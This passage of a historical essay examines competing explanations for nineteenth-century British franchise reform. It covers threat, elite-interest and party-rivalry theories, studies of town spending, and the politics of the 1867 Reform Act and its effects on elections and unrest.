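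Workers were less dependable. The Lancashire and Yorkshire Railway Company swore in 700 of its men as special constables in March 1848. The next day the men held a protest meeting and promised not to resist anyone fighting for fair representation. Some London workers agreed to defend their workplaces but refused to serve elsewhere. The government had enough other volunteers to do without these men, but it still relied on tens of thousands of citizens to keep order.

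Defenders of the theory also argue that the Chartists succeeded later, because politicians feared the movement would return and so passed further reforms. Quinault's *1848 and Parliamentary Reform* (1988) describes the usual view that 1848 ended Chartism as a major movement and began a long conservative calm, and links that year's events to the reform debates that followed. Governments introduced reform bills in 1852, 1854, 1859, 1860 and 1866 before one passed in 1867. A Reviews in History review of Robert Saunders's *Democracy and the Vote in British Politics, 1848-1867* says that MPs wanted a "resting place", a rule for who could vote that they could defend against later demands. They meant reform to prevent democracy, much as Grey had in 1832.

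Politicians who thought this way may well have had the Chartists in mind, but the evidence is indirect. The timing also fits badly with the model, in which the elite gives way only while the danger lasts. Russell's government introduced the first of these bills in 1852, when the Chartists collected fewer than 12,000 signatures. If fear of Chartism lay behind it, politicians were looking much further ahead than the model assumes. Any such fear was also too weak to get a bill through Parliament for another fifteen years.

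### How taxpayers came to accept the police

Acemoglu and Robinson treat repression and a wider franchise as alternatives. Cox and colleagues argue that in the 1830s a wider franchise made repression possible, because taxpayers agreed to pay for professional police after Parliament gave them control over the government.

Before the 1830s, Britain's landowners put up with frequent riots rather than pay for a police force that might serve the Crown. Parliament had controlled military spending since 1689, but the monarch still received a grant for life, the Civil List, to spend on civil government. Kings used it to buy MPs' loyalty with pensions, contracts and posts that involved little work. They might also have used police paid from the same fund as a weapon, as many Whigs believed Continental monarchs had done. In the countryside, landowners kept order themselves through the Yeomanry, a part-time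 volunteer cavalry, and paid into private associations that prosecuted thieves.

The Whigs removed the objection in three steps:

1. The Civil List Act of 1831 put all civil spending under Parliament's control.
2. The Reform Act of 1832 reduced the power of the Crown and its allies over elections and gave the vote to more property owners, who were harder to bribe or intimidate.
3. The Municipal Corporations Act of 1835 did the same for towns. It replaced corporations that were mostly unelected with councils that local taxpayers elected and that controlled the town's budget. It also required each council to set up a police force.

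The new police were by far the largest civil expense these towns had ever taken on. In 81 boroughs that set up forces in 1836, policing accounted for an average of 23 per cent of spending in 1837. If other costs stayed the same, total spending rose by about 30 per cent. National civil spending, which had been shrinking relative to the economy for twenty years, began to grow in the same period.

The order of events fits the argument, and Grey's ministers were already considering a national police force while the Reform Bill was before Parliament. But London got its police in 1829, under a Tory government and before any of these reforms. Parliament had to add special safeguards, including annual scrutiny of the accounts and a separate official to handle the money. This suggests control of spending was the main obstacle, as Cox and colleagues say, but also that Parliament could overcome it without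 widening the franchise.

Cox and colleagues also tested how local elites responded to disorder, using the Swing riots of 1830–31 since Chartist unrest began only in late 1838. They compared police spending in 119 English towns, none of which had a professional force before 1836. Towns with no Swing offender arrested within ten kilometres spent about sixpence per resident on police in 1837 and 1838. Towns with at least one such offender spent about eightpence, roughly 35 per cent more. The difference is significant only at the 10 per cent level, a weak standard of evidence, but it is larger and more reliable for towns with more than seven offenders nearby.

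Since every town had spent nothing in 1831, the test in effect compares riot-hit towns with others after 1836, and the two groups may have differed in ways unrelated to the riots. The test also cannot cleanly separate the two theories. Cox and colleagues argue that riots made elites want police because keeping order themselves was expensive, but people who feared a revolution in 1830 might have wanted police in 1837 because of that fear.

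Their evidence on MPs is more informative. On 15 November 1830, the Duke of Wellington's government lost a vote on the Civil List, which brought Grey and the Whigs to power. County MPs whose counties had seen more rioting were more likely to vote against Wellington, yet the leader of the Tory rebels, Sir Edward Knatchbull of Kent, opposed parliamentary reform. The rebels apparently wanted a government that would suppress the riots, which Wellington's had been slow to do. County MPs from riot-hit areas were also no more likely than others to mention disorder when debating reform, and places with more riots did not send more petitions for reform.

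Cox and colleagues use the same reasoning to reinterpret Aidt and Franck's finding that the Whigs gained more seats in 1831 where there were more riots. They suggest voters were rewarding the Whigs for restoring order or hoping for better policing. That may explain some of the gain, but by their own account police reform was hardly discussed in an election fought over the Reform Bill.

The new police forces were not yet strong enough to deal with Chartism alone. Few towns outside London had capable police in 1838–39, according to *Policing the Chartists* (2016), so the government relied on the army and lent London officers to trouble spots such as Birmingham. Most Chartists could not vote for the Parliament that extended professional policing to the counties in 1839, and their 1842 petition listed that law among its grievances.

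The franchise and repression can therefore grow together when the new voters have property to protect and others remain excluded. The 1832 Act spread power among more people, but it also helped the state resist the much larger number who still had none.

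## The case that the elite gained from a wider electorate

Reform gave the taxpayers who agreed to fund police in the 1830s more control over how the government spent their money. Lizzeri and Persico build a general theory on gains of this kind, and it does not require a threat from people without the vote. If they are right, a government with nothing to fear from its people may still widen the franchise, and superiority over foreign rivals would not by itself concentrate power in fewer hands at home.

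They argue that a small electorate is cheap to bribe, because a politician can win by giving money, jobs and contracts to a little over half of the few who vote. The politician then has little reason to spend on a public good, meaning a benefit, such as clean water, that cannot be confined to chosen supporters. When more people can vote, the same bribes buy a smaller share of the vote, while a public good reaches the new voters at no extra cost. Members of the elite who were missing out on the bribes therefore gain from a wider franchise.

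### A worked example

Lizzeri and Persico imagine a country in which everyone starts with one unit of money. The government can spend all of it on a public good worth G to each person, or tax people and give the proceeds to whomever it likes. Only half the people, the elite, can vote. One party announces its promises, a second party responds, and each voter chooses the party that offers them more.

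If G is 3, the first party promises the public good. If it promised money instead, the second party could take the money meant for a few voters and use it to outbid the first party for all the others.

The second party can still beat the offer of the public good by taxing everyone, including the people who cannot vote, and promising some voters slightly more than 3 units of money each. The country has one unit per person, so the party can pay almost a third of the population. Only half the population can vote, so that is almost two thirds of the electorate, which is enough to win.

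If everyone can vote, a party can still bribe a third of the population with the same money, but that is now only a third of the electorate. Bribing them no longer wins elections, so both parties promise the public good.

| | Half the population votes | Everyone votes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of voters a party can bribe | Two thirds | One third |
| Winning policy | Bribes | Public good |
| Value to the two thirds of the elite who got bribes | 3 | 3 |
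| Value to the other third of the elite | 0 | 3 |
| Value to people who had no vote at first | 0 | 3 |

Widening the franchise leaves two thirds of the elite as well off as before and makes the other third better off. Members who do not know in advance which group they will be in can expect 2 on average under the narrow franchise and 3 under the wide one, so they all have reason to support reform.

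The example works only if G is between 2 and 4. If G is below 2, the elite would do better to divide the country's money among itself, at 2 each. If G is above 4, a party cannot afford to bribe even half of the elite, so the party offering the public good wins even under the narrow franchise and the elite does not need new voters.

### When the elite would refuse

The elite is unanimous only because the example is so simple. In the full model, voters also care about matters such as religion and foreign policy, which makes some more loyal to their party than others. Parties spend their money on voters who switch easily and neglect the rest. The neglected voters may be a majority, but a party that promises them a public good wins few of them over, because many would stay with their own party, and it loses more votes than it gains because it has cut other people's bribes.

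Lizzeri and Persico prove that without a worthwhile public good, the whole elite opposes extending the vote, because politics is then only about dividing up money and each new voter takes a share. In the example, the average share of an elite member would fall from 2 to 1. They also prove that if the public good is valuable enough, a majority of the elite gains from reform, unless the government already spends everything on it. The voters who receive the most money never gain. Supporters of reform should therefore be the people who pay for patronage and get little back, which in Britain meant much of the commercial and urban middle class. Opponents should be those who live off patronage.

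The model fits gradual reform less well. In it, when a majority of the elite gains from new voters, that majority prefers a larger extension of the vote to a smaller one, yet the 1832 Act was modest. Lizzeri and Persico suggest that an elite able to choose its new voters would pick those least swayed by money, probably the better-off. That fits the £10 householders of 1832, but they add this point informally and do not prove it.

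### Cholera, sewers and the public purse

The public good in this argument is sanitation, which became far more valuable as towns grew. In the 1820s the population of Bradford rose by 78 per cent and that of Manchester by 47 per cent. In the 1830s life expectancy in the large provincial cities was 29 years, more than ten years below the national figure. Cholera killed 32,000 people in 1831–32, 62,000 in 1848–49, 20,000 in 1853–54 and 14,000 in 1866–67. Money gave limited protection. William Farr, who compiled the official statistics on deaths, warned in 1838 that epidemics starting in the east end of London spread to the west. Two of the cholera outbreaks coincided with the struggles over the first and second Reform Acts, but the deadliest began in 1848, the year Parliament rejected the last Chartist petition.

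The corporations that ran many towns did little about any of this. A royal commission of 1835 reported that some let land cheaply to their own members, and that many spent their funds on feasts and salaries for unimportant officers. At Cambridge, a council member openly defended using the corporation's property for the profit of individuals.

Parliament reformed the corporations in the Municipal Corporations Act of 1835, not in the Reform Act, so the theory depends on a link between the two acts. Lizzeri and Persico argue that politicians saw them as a single project. They quote Joseph Parkes, the commission's secretary, who wrote that "Municipal Reform is the steam engine for the Mill built by Parliamentary Reform".

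Russell had made a similar argument about Parliament in 1822, citing MPs' votes on spending he considered wasteful. Among members for boroughs with fewer than 500 inhabitants, 19 supported the spending and one opposed it. Among those for boroughs with more than 5,000 inhabitants, 47 supported it and 66 opposed it. Russell was a reformer and chose which spending to count, but the gap fits the theory's prediction and is too wide to dismiss easily.

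Public spending also gives the theory some support. Local government's share of all government spending rose from 17 per cent in 1790 to 41 per cent in 1890, and much of the increase went on sewers, water and paved roads. Spending on poor relief fell from a peak of 2 per cent of national income in 1820 to less than 1 per cent for most of the rest of the century. It fell after the 1832 Act, which counts against the view that the elite was buying off the poor. Lizzeri and Persico concede that the poor may have gained in ways these figures miss, such as the legal recognition of trade unions after 1867, and that payments to them grew after the 1890s.

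Parliament widened the vote for the councils that would build sewers while narrowing it for the bodies that controlled poor relief. Under the Poor Law of 1834, a wealthy property owner could cast up to six votes for the local board. This contrast is perhaps the best evidence in the paper, because an elite that wanted sewers and low spending on poor relief would have made both changes, while neither fear of the poor nor a general belief in democracy easily explains both.

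The timing is a problem, however. The table gives the composition of government spending, national and local together, in three years.

| Purpose | 1790 | 1840 | 1890 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National debt | 39% | 42% | 15% |
| Defence | 26% | 23% | 28% |
| Administration and other | 17% | 16% | 27% |
| Social services | 9% | 9% | 20% |
| Economic and environmental services | 9% | 9% | 15% |

In 1840, eight years after the first Reform Act, social, economic and environmental services together made up 18 per cent of public spending, the same share as in 1790. By 1890 their share had almost doubled, partly because the national debt cost less, which raised the share of everything else. But the services themselves also grew. Local authorities requested £11 million in subsidised government loans for sanitary works between 1848 and 1870, and £84 million between 1871 and 1897.

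Most of the sanitary spending therefore came after the second Act. Some historians say this was because the 1867 reform weakened the "shopocracy", the shopkeepers whose influence on borough councils had kept spending down. If so, the middle-class voters of the 1830s resisted the spending that was supposed to make their votes valuable to the elite.

Lizzeri and Persico suggest that schooling was a second public good that motivated the later reforms, because employers wanted skilled workers. Parliament began to build a national system of elementary schools in 1870, and local spending on education rose eightfold between 1881 and 1905. Lizzeri and Persico are more tentative about schooling than about sanitation, and the dates alone do not show that employers backed a wider franchise to get schools.

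### What poorer voters did to town spending

Spending on sewers and water rose across the country after 1867, but it might have risen regardless of who could vote. A better test is whether it rose faster in towns where more people could vote. Town councils suit this test because they spent mainly on sanitation and other public goods, and the law did not let them provide poor relief. They relied on the rates, a local tax charged at the same percentage of every property's value. The share of men who could vote in council elections also varied widely from town to town, partly because local officials disagreed about whether tenants could vote if their landlords paid their rates.

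*Gradual Franchise Extensions and Government Spending in Nineteenth-Century England* (Chapman, 2024) measures how each town's taxes and spending changed as its franchise changed, using 4,810 yearly observations from 150 towns in England and Wales between 1867 and 1900. It allows for national trends, population growth and overcrowding. Spending was highest when about half of adult men could vote. As the vote spread further, spending fell by up to about 25 per cent of the typical town's level, and tax receipts by up to about 15 per cent.

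Towns with wide and narrow franchises may have differed in other ways that affected spending, so Chapman also examined national reforms of 1869–78, which councils could not control. Parliament shortened the time voters had to have lived in a town and guaranteed the vote to tenants who paid rates through their landlords. Taxes and spending then grew more slowly in towns where these reforms increased the share of poor voters than in other towns.

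Until 1894, some towns gave wealthy residents up to twelve votes each and had no secret ballot. Parliament then imposed one vote per household and secret voting, which towns with a royal charter already had. *Democratic reform and opposition to government expenditure* (Chapman 2018) compared 321 of the reformed towns with 120 chartered ones between 1883 and 1902.

Chapman expected the effect to depend on which class had been in control, and estimated the middle class's strength from the ratio of households with one servant to those with several. Compared with what the chartered towns' experience would suggest, reform lowered yearly spending per person by almost 20 per cent of the average where the middle class had been strong, but had no clear effect where the upper class had been strong. Parliament changed the number of votes and the secrecy of voting together, so the comparison cannot separate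 their effects.

Chapman thinks poor voters wanted lower taxes because they needed the money for food. In a survey from 1889–90, families with incomes up to twice the poverty line spent about half their income on food, and about 85 per cent on food, clothing, rent and fuel together. The rich also disliked the rates, because they paid the most, so the middle class were the main supporters of spending. There is little direct evidence of what poor voters thought. In Toxteth, beside Liverpool, a council that favoured spending won in 1877 only because wealthier residents had extra votes.

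Aidt, Daunton and Dutta found the opposite pattern in an earlier study, *The Retrenchment Hypothesis and the Extension of the Franchise* (2008), which examined 75 boroughs in 1868, 1871 and 1886. Spending fell as the vote reached the middle class and rose as it spread further, which fits the complaints about the shopocracy. Chapman repeated their analysis and attributes the difference to having more complete data. Chapman's result is probably more reliable because it draws on yearly figures for twice as many towns, but the disagreement leaves some doubt about which class wanted sewers.

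Evidence from London supports the idea that taxes shaped what voters wanted. *Voting Suffrage and the Political Budget Cycle* (Aidt and Mooney, 2014) covers the London boroughs between 1902 and 1937. In election years, councils cut taxes when the right to vote depended on paying local tax, but raised capital spending when all adult residents could vote.

Chapman concludes that demand for more public spending cannot explain why the town franchise widened. This is a serious objection to Lizzeri and Persico's account of the later reforms, since an elite that wanted sewers would have done better to stop extending the vote once about half of men had it. The objection is weaker for their account of 1832, because Chapman also finds that spending rose as the vote spread from the rich to the middle class. Politicians in 1832 and 1867 also could not have known how the new voters would behave.

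The finding also suggests that some of the elite could gain by enfranchising the poor. If rich and poor both wanted low taxes, together they could outvote the middle class. Chapman offers this as a possible reason for extending the vote to a great many people at once, citing the support of Benjamin Disraeli, the Conservative leader in the Commons, for the 1867 Act. The explanation is tentative because the evidence comes from town councils and Disraeli had more immediate party reasons.

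### Manufacturers against landowners

In a different version of the argument, one part of the elite recruits new voters to defeat another. Llavador and Oxoby (2004), in *Partisan Competition, Growth and the Franchise*, divide society into landowners, manufacturers and workers. The government can tax everyone to pay for things that help industry, such as roads and schools. Landowners want none of this spending because they pay the tax and gain nothing. Manufacturers want some, and industrial workers want more because it raises their wages. Farm workers want less than industrial workers because they benefit less.

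In a hypothetical electorate of 30 landowners and 20 manufacturers, the landowners can block all such spending. If a party of manufacturers holds office, it can give the vote to 30 industrial workers, who balance the landowners and leave the deciding vote with a manufacturer of average wealth. Adding more workers would push taxes above the level this manufacturer wants, so the party stops there.

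A partial extension of the vote helps only the manufacturers, because an income test admits the better-paid industrial workers first. A party of landowners should therefore keep the vote within the elite or, if farm workers are numerous and want low taxes, give it to everyone.

Llavador and Oxoby say that Britain fits their theory because Liberals, the successors of the Whigs, wanted limited extensions of the vote and Conservatives wanted broader ones. The Acts of 1867 and 1884 fit much less well. In 1867 a Conservative government enfranchised working men in the boroughs but left out most farm labourers, a partial extension that, under the theory, a party of landowners should have avoided. In 1884 a Liberal government enfranchised the farm labourers. The 1832 Act fits better because it was a limited reform that strengthened the industrial towns, although most of the new voters there were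 middle-class householders, not workers.

Ansell and Samuels, in *Inequality and Democratisation*, argue that the newly rich wanted the vote to protect their property from the state. In their model, a landed elite can tax or seize the wealth of everyone else. As industry grows, manufacturers and merchants have more to lose and become better able to fight. The model therefore predicts that they will lead the demand for reform, and that landowners will give way when they expect to lose a conflict. Unlike Lizzeri and Persico's explanation, this one depends on a threat to the elite, but the threat comes from people with property.

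The theory implies that inequality can help democracy if it comes from the growth of industry. Ansell and Samuels contrast Britain in 1867, which had a Gini coefficient of 0.51, with China in 1880, where most people were equally poor and the coefficient was 0.24. Acemoglu and Robinson cite a higher estimate for Britain in 1871. In data for many countries from 1850 to 1993, an autocracy with very high income inequality was four to six times as likely to become democratic in a given year as one with very low inequality. The change was eight to twelve times less likely where landownership was very unequal. Both results lost statistical significance in the strictest test, which compared each country only with itself and allowed for worldwide trends.

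This theory fits Britain's middle classes well in 1832, when manufacturers in towns without MPs joined the campaign for reform. But by 1867 many of them had been voting for 35 years, so their need for protection cannot explain why Parliament then gave working men the vote. The statistical test has a similar weakness as evidence about Britain. It counts a country as democratic once half its men can vote, and Britain reached that level only with the 1884 Act, whose main beneficiaries included farm labourers with little property to protect.

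All of these theories except Chapman's suggestion about taxes imply that commercial and industrial interests would push for reform and landowners would resist it. The Tory peers who fought the first Bill behaved as expected. But the Whigs who introduced it were led by landed aristocrats, and in 1867 the Conservatives, the party closest to the landed interest, passed a larger extension than the Whigs had. Economic interests help explain why reform had support within the elite, but they are a poor predictor of which politicians would carry it through.

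## Party rivalry and the passage of the 1867 Act

In June 1866 the Conservatives helped to defeat a Liberal bill to give the vote to a modest number of working men. By August 1867, without a majority in the Commons, they had passed an Act that enfranchised about four times as many. The interests of landowners and manufacturers had hardly changed in those fourteen months. Some historians attribute the reversal to the Conservatives' wish to beat the Liberals, and others to the crowds that gathered in Hyde Park and the industrial towns.

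### Why earlier bills failed

Saunders, in the book reviewed in Reviews in History, argues that the five bills before 1867 failed because MPs could not agree how far to go, although hardly any opposed all change. Most of the bills still required a borough voter to occupy property above a fixed value, but lowered that value from £10. Carlisle, in *On the Second Reform Act, 1867*, quotes a Conservative MP's list of the figures: £5 in 1852, £6 in 1854 and 1860, and £7 in 1866.

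Each figure would have produced a different electorate, so MPs judged a bill partly by the seats it would win or lose them. In 1859 the Liberals opposed a Conservative bill partly because it would have taken county votes away from men who owned property in towns, most of whom they counted as supporters. They turned the Conservatives out, arguing that the bill did not go far enough, then failed to pass one of their own. Saunders argues that this record had become an embarrassment by 1866 because many Liberal candidates had promised to lower the borough threshold.

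Lord Palmerston, the Liberal Prime Minister, had felt no urgency about reform. He died in October 1865 and Russell, now an earl, succeeded him. In March 1866 Gladstone, who led for the government in the Commons, proposed to lower the borough threshold from £10 of rent a year to £7. He expected the change to add 156,000 voters. Berlinski and Dewan (2010), in *Did the Extension of the Franchise Increase the Liberal Vote*, cite estimates that an unskilled worker's family typically paid between £6 10s and £7 16s, so the new threshold would have given the vote to some unskilled workers and not others.

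Even this was opposed by a group of Liberals led by Robert Lowe, who thought working men unfit to vote. Their critics called them Adullamites, after the malcontents in the Old Testament who gathered in the cave of Adullam. In April they backed a motion to delay the bill until the government published its plan for redistributing seats, which the government defeated by 5 votes out of 631.

The bill fell over how to measure the £7 threshold. On 18 June Lord Dunkellin, a Liberal, proposed using a house's rateable value instead of its rent. Rateable value was lower because local officials deducted a percentage for repairs and insurance, which each parish set for itself. In Exeter the deduction ran from 15 to 50 per cent, so to qualify a man would have needed a house renting for about £8 5s a year in one parish and £14 in another. The change would have excluded about 60,000 of the men Gladstone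 wanted to enfranchise. The amendment passed by 11 votes, with 44 Liberals voting against their own government, and the ministers resigned.

### Disraeli's bill and its safeguards

Lord Derby formed a Conservative government, with Disraeli leading it in the Commons. They tried to avoid a bill, and in February 1867 offered the House general resolutions on reform instead. When that failed, they had to produce a bill quickly. The cabinet had agreed on a broad plan, but on 24 February Lord Cranborne, who had been studying the figures, threatened to resign over it. Ministers hurriedly settled on a £6 threshold instead, in what became known as the "Ten Minutes Bill". Few people liked it, and on 2 March Gathorne Hardy, another member of the cabinet, wrote, "The political situation is horrible, but can we retrace our steps?" The cabinet returned to the broad plan that day, and Cranborne and two colleagues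 resigned.

The bill that Disraeli introduced on 18 March set no fixed threshold for householders in the boroughs. Any man could vote if he had lived in the borough for two years and paid his own rates. Disraeli argued that a threshold of £7 or £6 would invite demands for a lower one, while a rule based on paying rates could last. As safeguards, he added special votes for the better-off. By his own figures, these would add 305,000 votes, more than the 237,000 men the ratepaying rule would enfranchise.

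| Safeguard in the March bill | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Two years' residence | The Commons cut it to one year on 2 May, against the government's wishes |
| A second vote for householders who paid £1 a year in direct taxes | Disappeared as MPs amended the bill |
| Votes for graduates, professional men and men with £50 in savings | Disappeared as MPs amended the bill |
| Voters must pay their rates in person | Disraeli gave up its main effect on 17 May |

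The last safeguard mattered most, because landlords usually paid the rates on cheap houses and added the money to the rent. This arrangement, called compounding, suited everyone involved, but it kept tenants' names off the list of ratepayers that officials used to draw up the electoral register. In the London parish of St Giles in 1865, only five of the 4,921 such tenants whose houses met the old £10 qualification had the vote. Disraeli's bill would have left most compounders without the vote.

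Gladstone attacked the rule on 12 April. Hansard records Disraeli saying that the government was "most desirous" of a vote that night. The government won by 310 to 289 because Liberals defected again. On 9 May it won another vote on compounders by more than 60.

Eight days later Grosvenor Hodgkinson, a little-known Liberal, proposed abolishing compounding in the boroughs. Every tenant would then have to pay his own rates, and so would qualify to vote. Disraeli accepted the amendment that evening in a half-empty House, without a vote and without consulting the cabinet. He could say he had kept his principle that voters must pay rates, but it no longer excluded many people.

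Carlisle estimates that the amendment enfranchised about half a million people, more than twice the number Disraeli had said the ratepaying rule would. Berlinski and Dewan count 544,661 registered borough voters in England, Wales and Scotland in 1865 and 1,369,848 in 1868, a rise of 152 per cent. The number of county voters rose by 47 per cent.

The Commons passed the bill on 15 July without voting on the finished scheme as a whole. Derby called the bill a "leap in the dark", and one peer joked that only the word "Whereas" survived from the original.

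Abolishing compounding proved much harder than Hodgkinson had supposed. Tenants who had paid their rates as part of their weekly rent now owed several months' money at once, and the MP for Hackney estimated that officials there had issued 100,000 summonses for non-payment. In 1869, after three quiet debates, a Liberal government restored compounding but required officials to list the tenants as ratepayers anyway. Carlisle considers this obscure law a reform act in its own right because it let poor tenants vote without finding the lump sum.

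### The party explanation

Cowling (1967), in the *Introduction* to a book on the Act, complains that earlier historians overstated the Radicals' power and understated the gentry's. According to The Spectator's *Trust the people?* (1967), a review of the book, Cowling thinks that Derby and Disraeli wanted to take over the middle ground that Palmerston had held for ten years. In his account, they wanted to attract moderate men of property without losing the country gentlemen, and to show that Conservatives could govern, but they had no plan to make their party democratic.

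On this view, the Conservatives were consistent in blocking a small reform and then passing a large one. The 1866 bill came with a Liberal plan for redistributing seats, which Derby said would mean "the extinction of the Conservative party". In 1867 the Conservatives were drawing up the plan themselves, and a party risks less by widening the vote if it has a large say in how votes turn into seats.

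In *The acceptance of Hodgkinson's amendment*, a chapter of the same book, Cowling also explains why Disraeli gave way so quickly in May. On 2 May the government had resisted the change to the residence rule and lost, partly because many Conservatives abstained and some voted with the other side. It could not sensibly call an election over such a point, and Disraeli did not want to resign. It was safer to concede before another defeat, because if he kept resisting amendments, losing and then accepting them, MPs would stop believing that he controlled events.

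Disraeli's own account fits this closely. On 18 May he wrote to explain himself to Hardy, who had been on the Isle of Wight the day before. He had learned that independent Liberals and many Conservatives would support Hodgkinson, and that Gladstone meant to make the abolition of compounding his own cause. Only 45 Conservatives were in the House, against about 100 on Gladstone's side. Disraeli decided to take a step that would "destroy the present agitation and extinguish Gladstone & Co." He wanted to win Hardy over, so he had reason to make an improvised surrender sound like deliberate tactics. Even so, he presented beating Gladstone as a benefit that a fellow minister would value.

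Himmelfarb (1966), in *The Politics of Democracy*, also puts politicians at the centre but gives Disraeli more credit for ideas. She rejects the view that social change made the Act inevitable, whether as the triumph of progress or as a victory for the working class. Berlinski and Dewan cite the article for the view that Disraeli wanted a Conservative majority drawn from every class. He believed that ordinary people were at heart attached to the country's institutions, so he could accept large numbers of new voters more calmly than Gladstone, who was still arguing about a £5 threshold for the vote in 1867.

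Disraeli did make this claim afterwards. In a speech reproduced on the Victorian Web, he told the Commons that the amended bill was in harmony with the policy his party had "always maintained", and the opposition laughed. They had reason to, because between 1851 and 1864 the Conservatives had fought off three government reform bills and three private motions to extend the vote, and in 1866 Disraeli had predicted that reform would fill the Commons with "selfish and obscure mediocrities". A belief that allowed him to oppose reform in 1866 and support it in 1867 cannot explain why he switched.

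Saunders offers an explanation that depends less on Disraeli's convictions. In a reply to the review of his book, he argues that the Tories' resistance in 1832 had marked them as the party that distrusted the people. A second Liberal reform act would have made that reputation permanent, while a bolder Conservative one might end it. This explains why Disraeli wanted to outbid the Liberals as well as defeat them, and why he was indifferent to detail, since the party would get the credit whatever the Act contained.

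Some Conservatives had another reason to prefer a very wide franchise to a moderate one. In June 1867 Hardy noted in his diary a bishop's remark that "our security is in going lower than the combining classes", meaning the skilled workers who belonged to trade unions. The bishop hoped that poorer men would outvote them. This thinking may have helped uneasy Conservatives to accept the bill, though there is no sign that it produced it.

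### The crowds in Hyde Park

The rival explanation is pressure from outside Parliament. On 23 July 1866, a month after the Liberal government fell, the largely working-class Reform League marched to Hyde Park for a meeting and found the gates shut. A crowd of perhaps 200,000 broke in, either deliberately or through the pressure of numbers. The police could not control the park for three days, and the government sent in troops. Reports of the harm range from damaged flowerbeds alone to a death and many injuries. That autumn reformers held large, mostly orderly meetings, including one of 130,000 people in Glasgow.

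The League called another meeting in the park for 6 May 1867. The government banned it, then let it go ahead. Disraeli accepted Hodgkinson's amendment eleven days later. The historian Royden Harrison connects the two retreats, arguing that the working class had by then reached a stage at which it was "safe to concede its enfranchisement and dangerous to withhold it". On this account, workers had to seem moderate as well as strong, because fear alone would not have led ministers to give votes to people they expected to use them for revolution.

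Himmelfarb replies that ministers let it be known at least two days beforehand that the meeting could take place, that nothing happened there, and that the government had decided on its reform concession long before. The last point is only partly right. The cabinet had accepted household suffrage in principle by March, but Disraeli told Hardy that two months earlier it had been impossible to abolish compounding, and he took expert advice on how to do it only shortly before he gave way.

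The order of events is a better argument against Harrison. The Commons cut the residence requirement on 2 May, four days before the meeting. On 9 May, three days after it, the government held firm on compounders and won easily. If the crowd had frightened MPs into a wider franchise, that vote should have gone the other way. According to Disraeli's letter, the change between then and 17 May was that he heard how MPs on both sides intended to vote.

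The letter does not rule out popular pressure. Disraeli mentions "a very great change" in public opinion about compounding and "the present agitation", though he may have meant the quarrel over rates and not the Reform League. Hardy was collecting the seals because Spencer Walpole, the Home Secretary, had resigned over his handling of Hyde Park. In 1868 Hardy told the Commons that the situation in Parliament had made reform necessary, "not on account of disturbance out of doors". A minister was unlikely to admit giving in to a riot, but Hardy's private diary for spring 1867 is also mostly about divisions, colleagues and Gladstone.

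The agitation was also less united than it looked. In *The public agitation*, another chapter of the book, Cowling describes an alliance of working-class and middle-class groups that wanted different measures at different speeds and kept up a common front only from July 1866 to April 1867. The alliance had begun to split before the biggest concession.

Saunders's division of the credit fits these facts best. The demonstrations kept reform on the agenda and made it hard for a government to end the session of 1867 without an Act, but the Act's contents depended on bargaining among MPs. Unlike in 1831, the public had no general election during the struggle in which to decide the matter. The riots also cannot explain why reform returned, since Gladstone introduced his bill four months before the gates of Hyde Park gave way. In April 1866, Lowe accused MPs of destroying the constitution "uncoerced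 by any external force, not borne down by any internal calamity".

If party rivalry was the main reason the 1867 Act passed, a dominant state can widen the vote even when its rulers are not much afraid of their people. But this can happen only where rulers can lose office to rivals. Derby and Disraeli were competing for power in a Parliament that had brought down a government the year before.

### Whether the new voters helped the Liberals

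The Liberals won the general election of 1868 comfortably. The Act had added voters mainly in the boroughs, where the Liberals were strong. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that this practically guaranteed a Conservative defeat, which no party would choose, and they treat the election result as evidence against the party explanation.

Berlinski and Dewan tested whether the new voters caused the Liberal victory. They compared the 1865 and 1868 elections in 113 boroughs in England, Wales and Scotland whose boundaries and number of seats stayed the same. The average electorate rose from 2,628 to 5,715, with much larger increases in some boroughs than in others. If the new voters favoured the Liberals, the party should have gained most where the electorate grew most. Comparing boroughs with one another also removes the effect of any national swing to the Liberals that would have happened without reform.

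An earlier version of *The political consequences of franchise extension* (2011) found no detectable gain for the Liberals. Where the electorate doubled, their share of the vote rose by about 4 percentage points more than where it did not grow, and their share of seats fell by about 4 points. Neither figure is distinguishable from zero. The Act made elections more competitive, however. A doubling of the electorate cut the share of uncontested seats by about 22 points, mostly because more Liberals stood. The published version reaches the same conclusion.

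The Act could have helped the Liberals noticeably without this study detecting it. Only 62 of the boroughs had contests in both years, and the margin of error on the Liberal vote share runs from a loss of about 5 points to a gain of about 13. To guard against errors in the voting registers, Berlinski and Dewan also used each borough's electorate in 1832 and population in 1861 to predict how much its electorate would grow. The estimated Liberal gain then rose to about 15 points, again with a wide margin of error.

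Still, the result removes the main support for Acemoglu and Robinson's objection. The Conservatives' defeat in 1868 does not show that passing the Act ruined them. The Liberals already held 73 per cent of the seats in these boroughs in 1865, so the Conservatives had little to lose there. The Conservatives won the next election, in 1874, and Berlinski and Dewan find no link between that victory and the growth of the electorate either.

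The finding gives no more support to the idea that Disraeli had discovered a mass of natural Conservatives. On this evidence, neither party gained much from the new voters. The calculations that mattered in 1867 were probably about the immediate aims of staying in office, dividing the Liberals, controlling the redistribution of seats and taking credit for reform. Achieving these would have brought benefits however the new electors voted.

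### Whether the Act reduced unrest

The threat theory also predicts that people who get the vote become less likely to riot, which could be true even if fear was not the main reason for the Act. Rohner and Saia (2020), in *Ballot or Bullet*, tested this in 184 boroughs in England and Wales. They used a computer to search about 230,000 newspaper articles for reports of riots and similar violence in each borough in each month of 1868 and 1869, and found some for 22 per cent of these borough-months. They then asked whether, after the new electors first voted in the November 1868 election, violence fell more in the boroughs that had gained more of them.

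Poorer boroughs gained more voters, but they might have become calmer for other reasons, such as a recovering economy. To account for this, Rohner and Saia used the number of houses that fell just below the old £10 line. Two boroughs with the same average rent and the same inequality of rents could still differ, almost by chance, in how many houses were worth between £4 and £10, and so in how many voters they gained.

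The average borough's electorate grew by 89 per cent. An increase of that size cut the likelihood of violence in a given month by about 9 percentage points, or 40 per cent of the usual level. The result held when Rohner and Saia changed the search terms, the period and the statistical method. The boroughs whose electorates grew most had not been unusually violent or peaceful before the election. As a check, Rohner and Saia looked for an effect on newspaper reports of sport and found none.

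Landlords had often paid the rates on houses just under the £10 line. Their tenants faced the summonses of 1868 and gained most when Parliament restored compounding in July 1869, so some of the calm may have come from the end of that dispute. These places had no extra violence before the election, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

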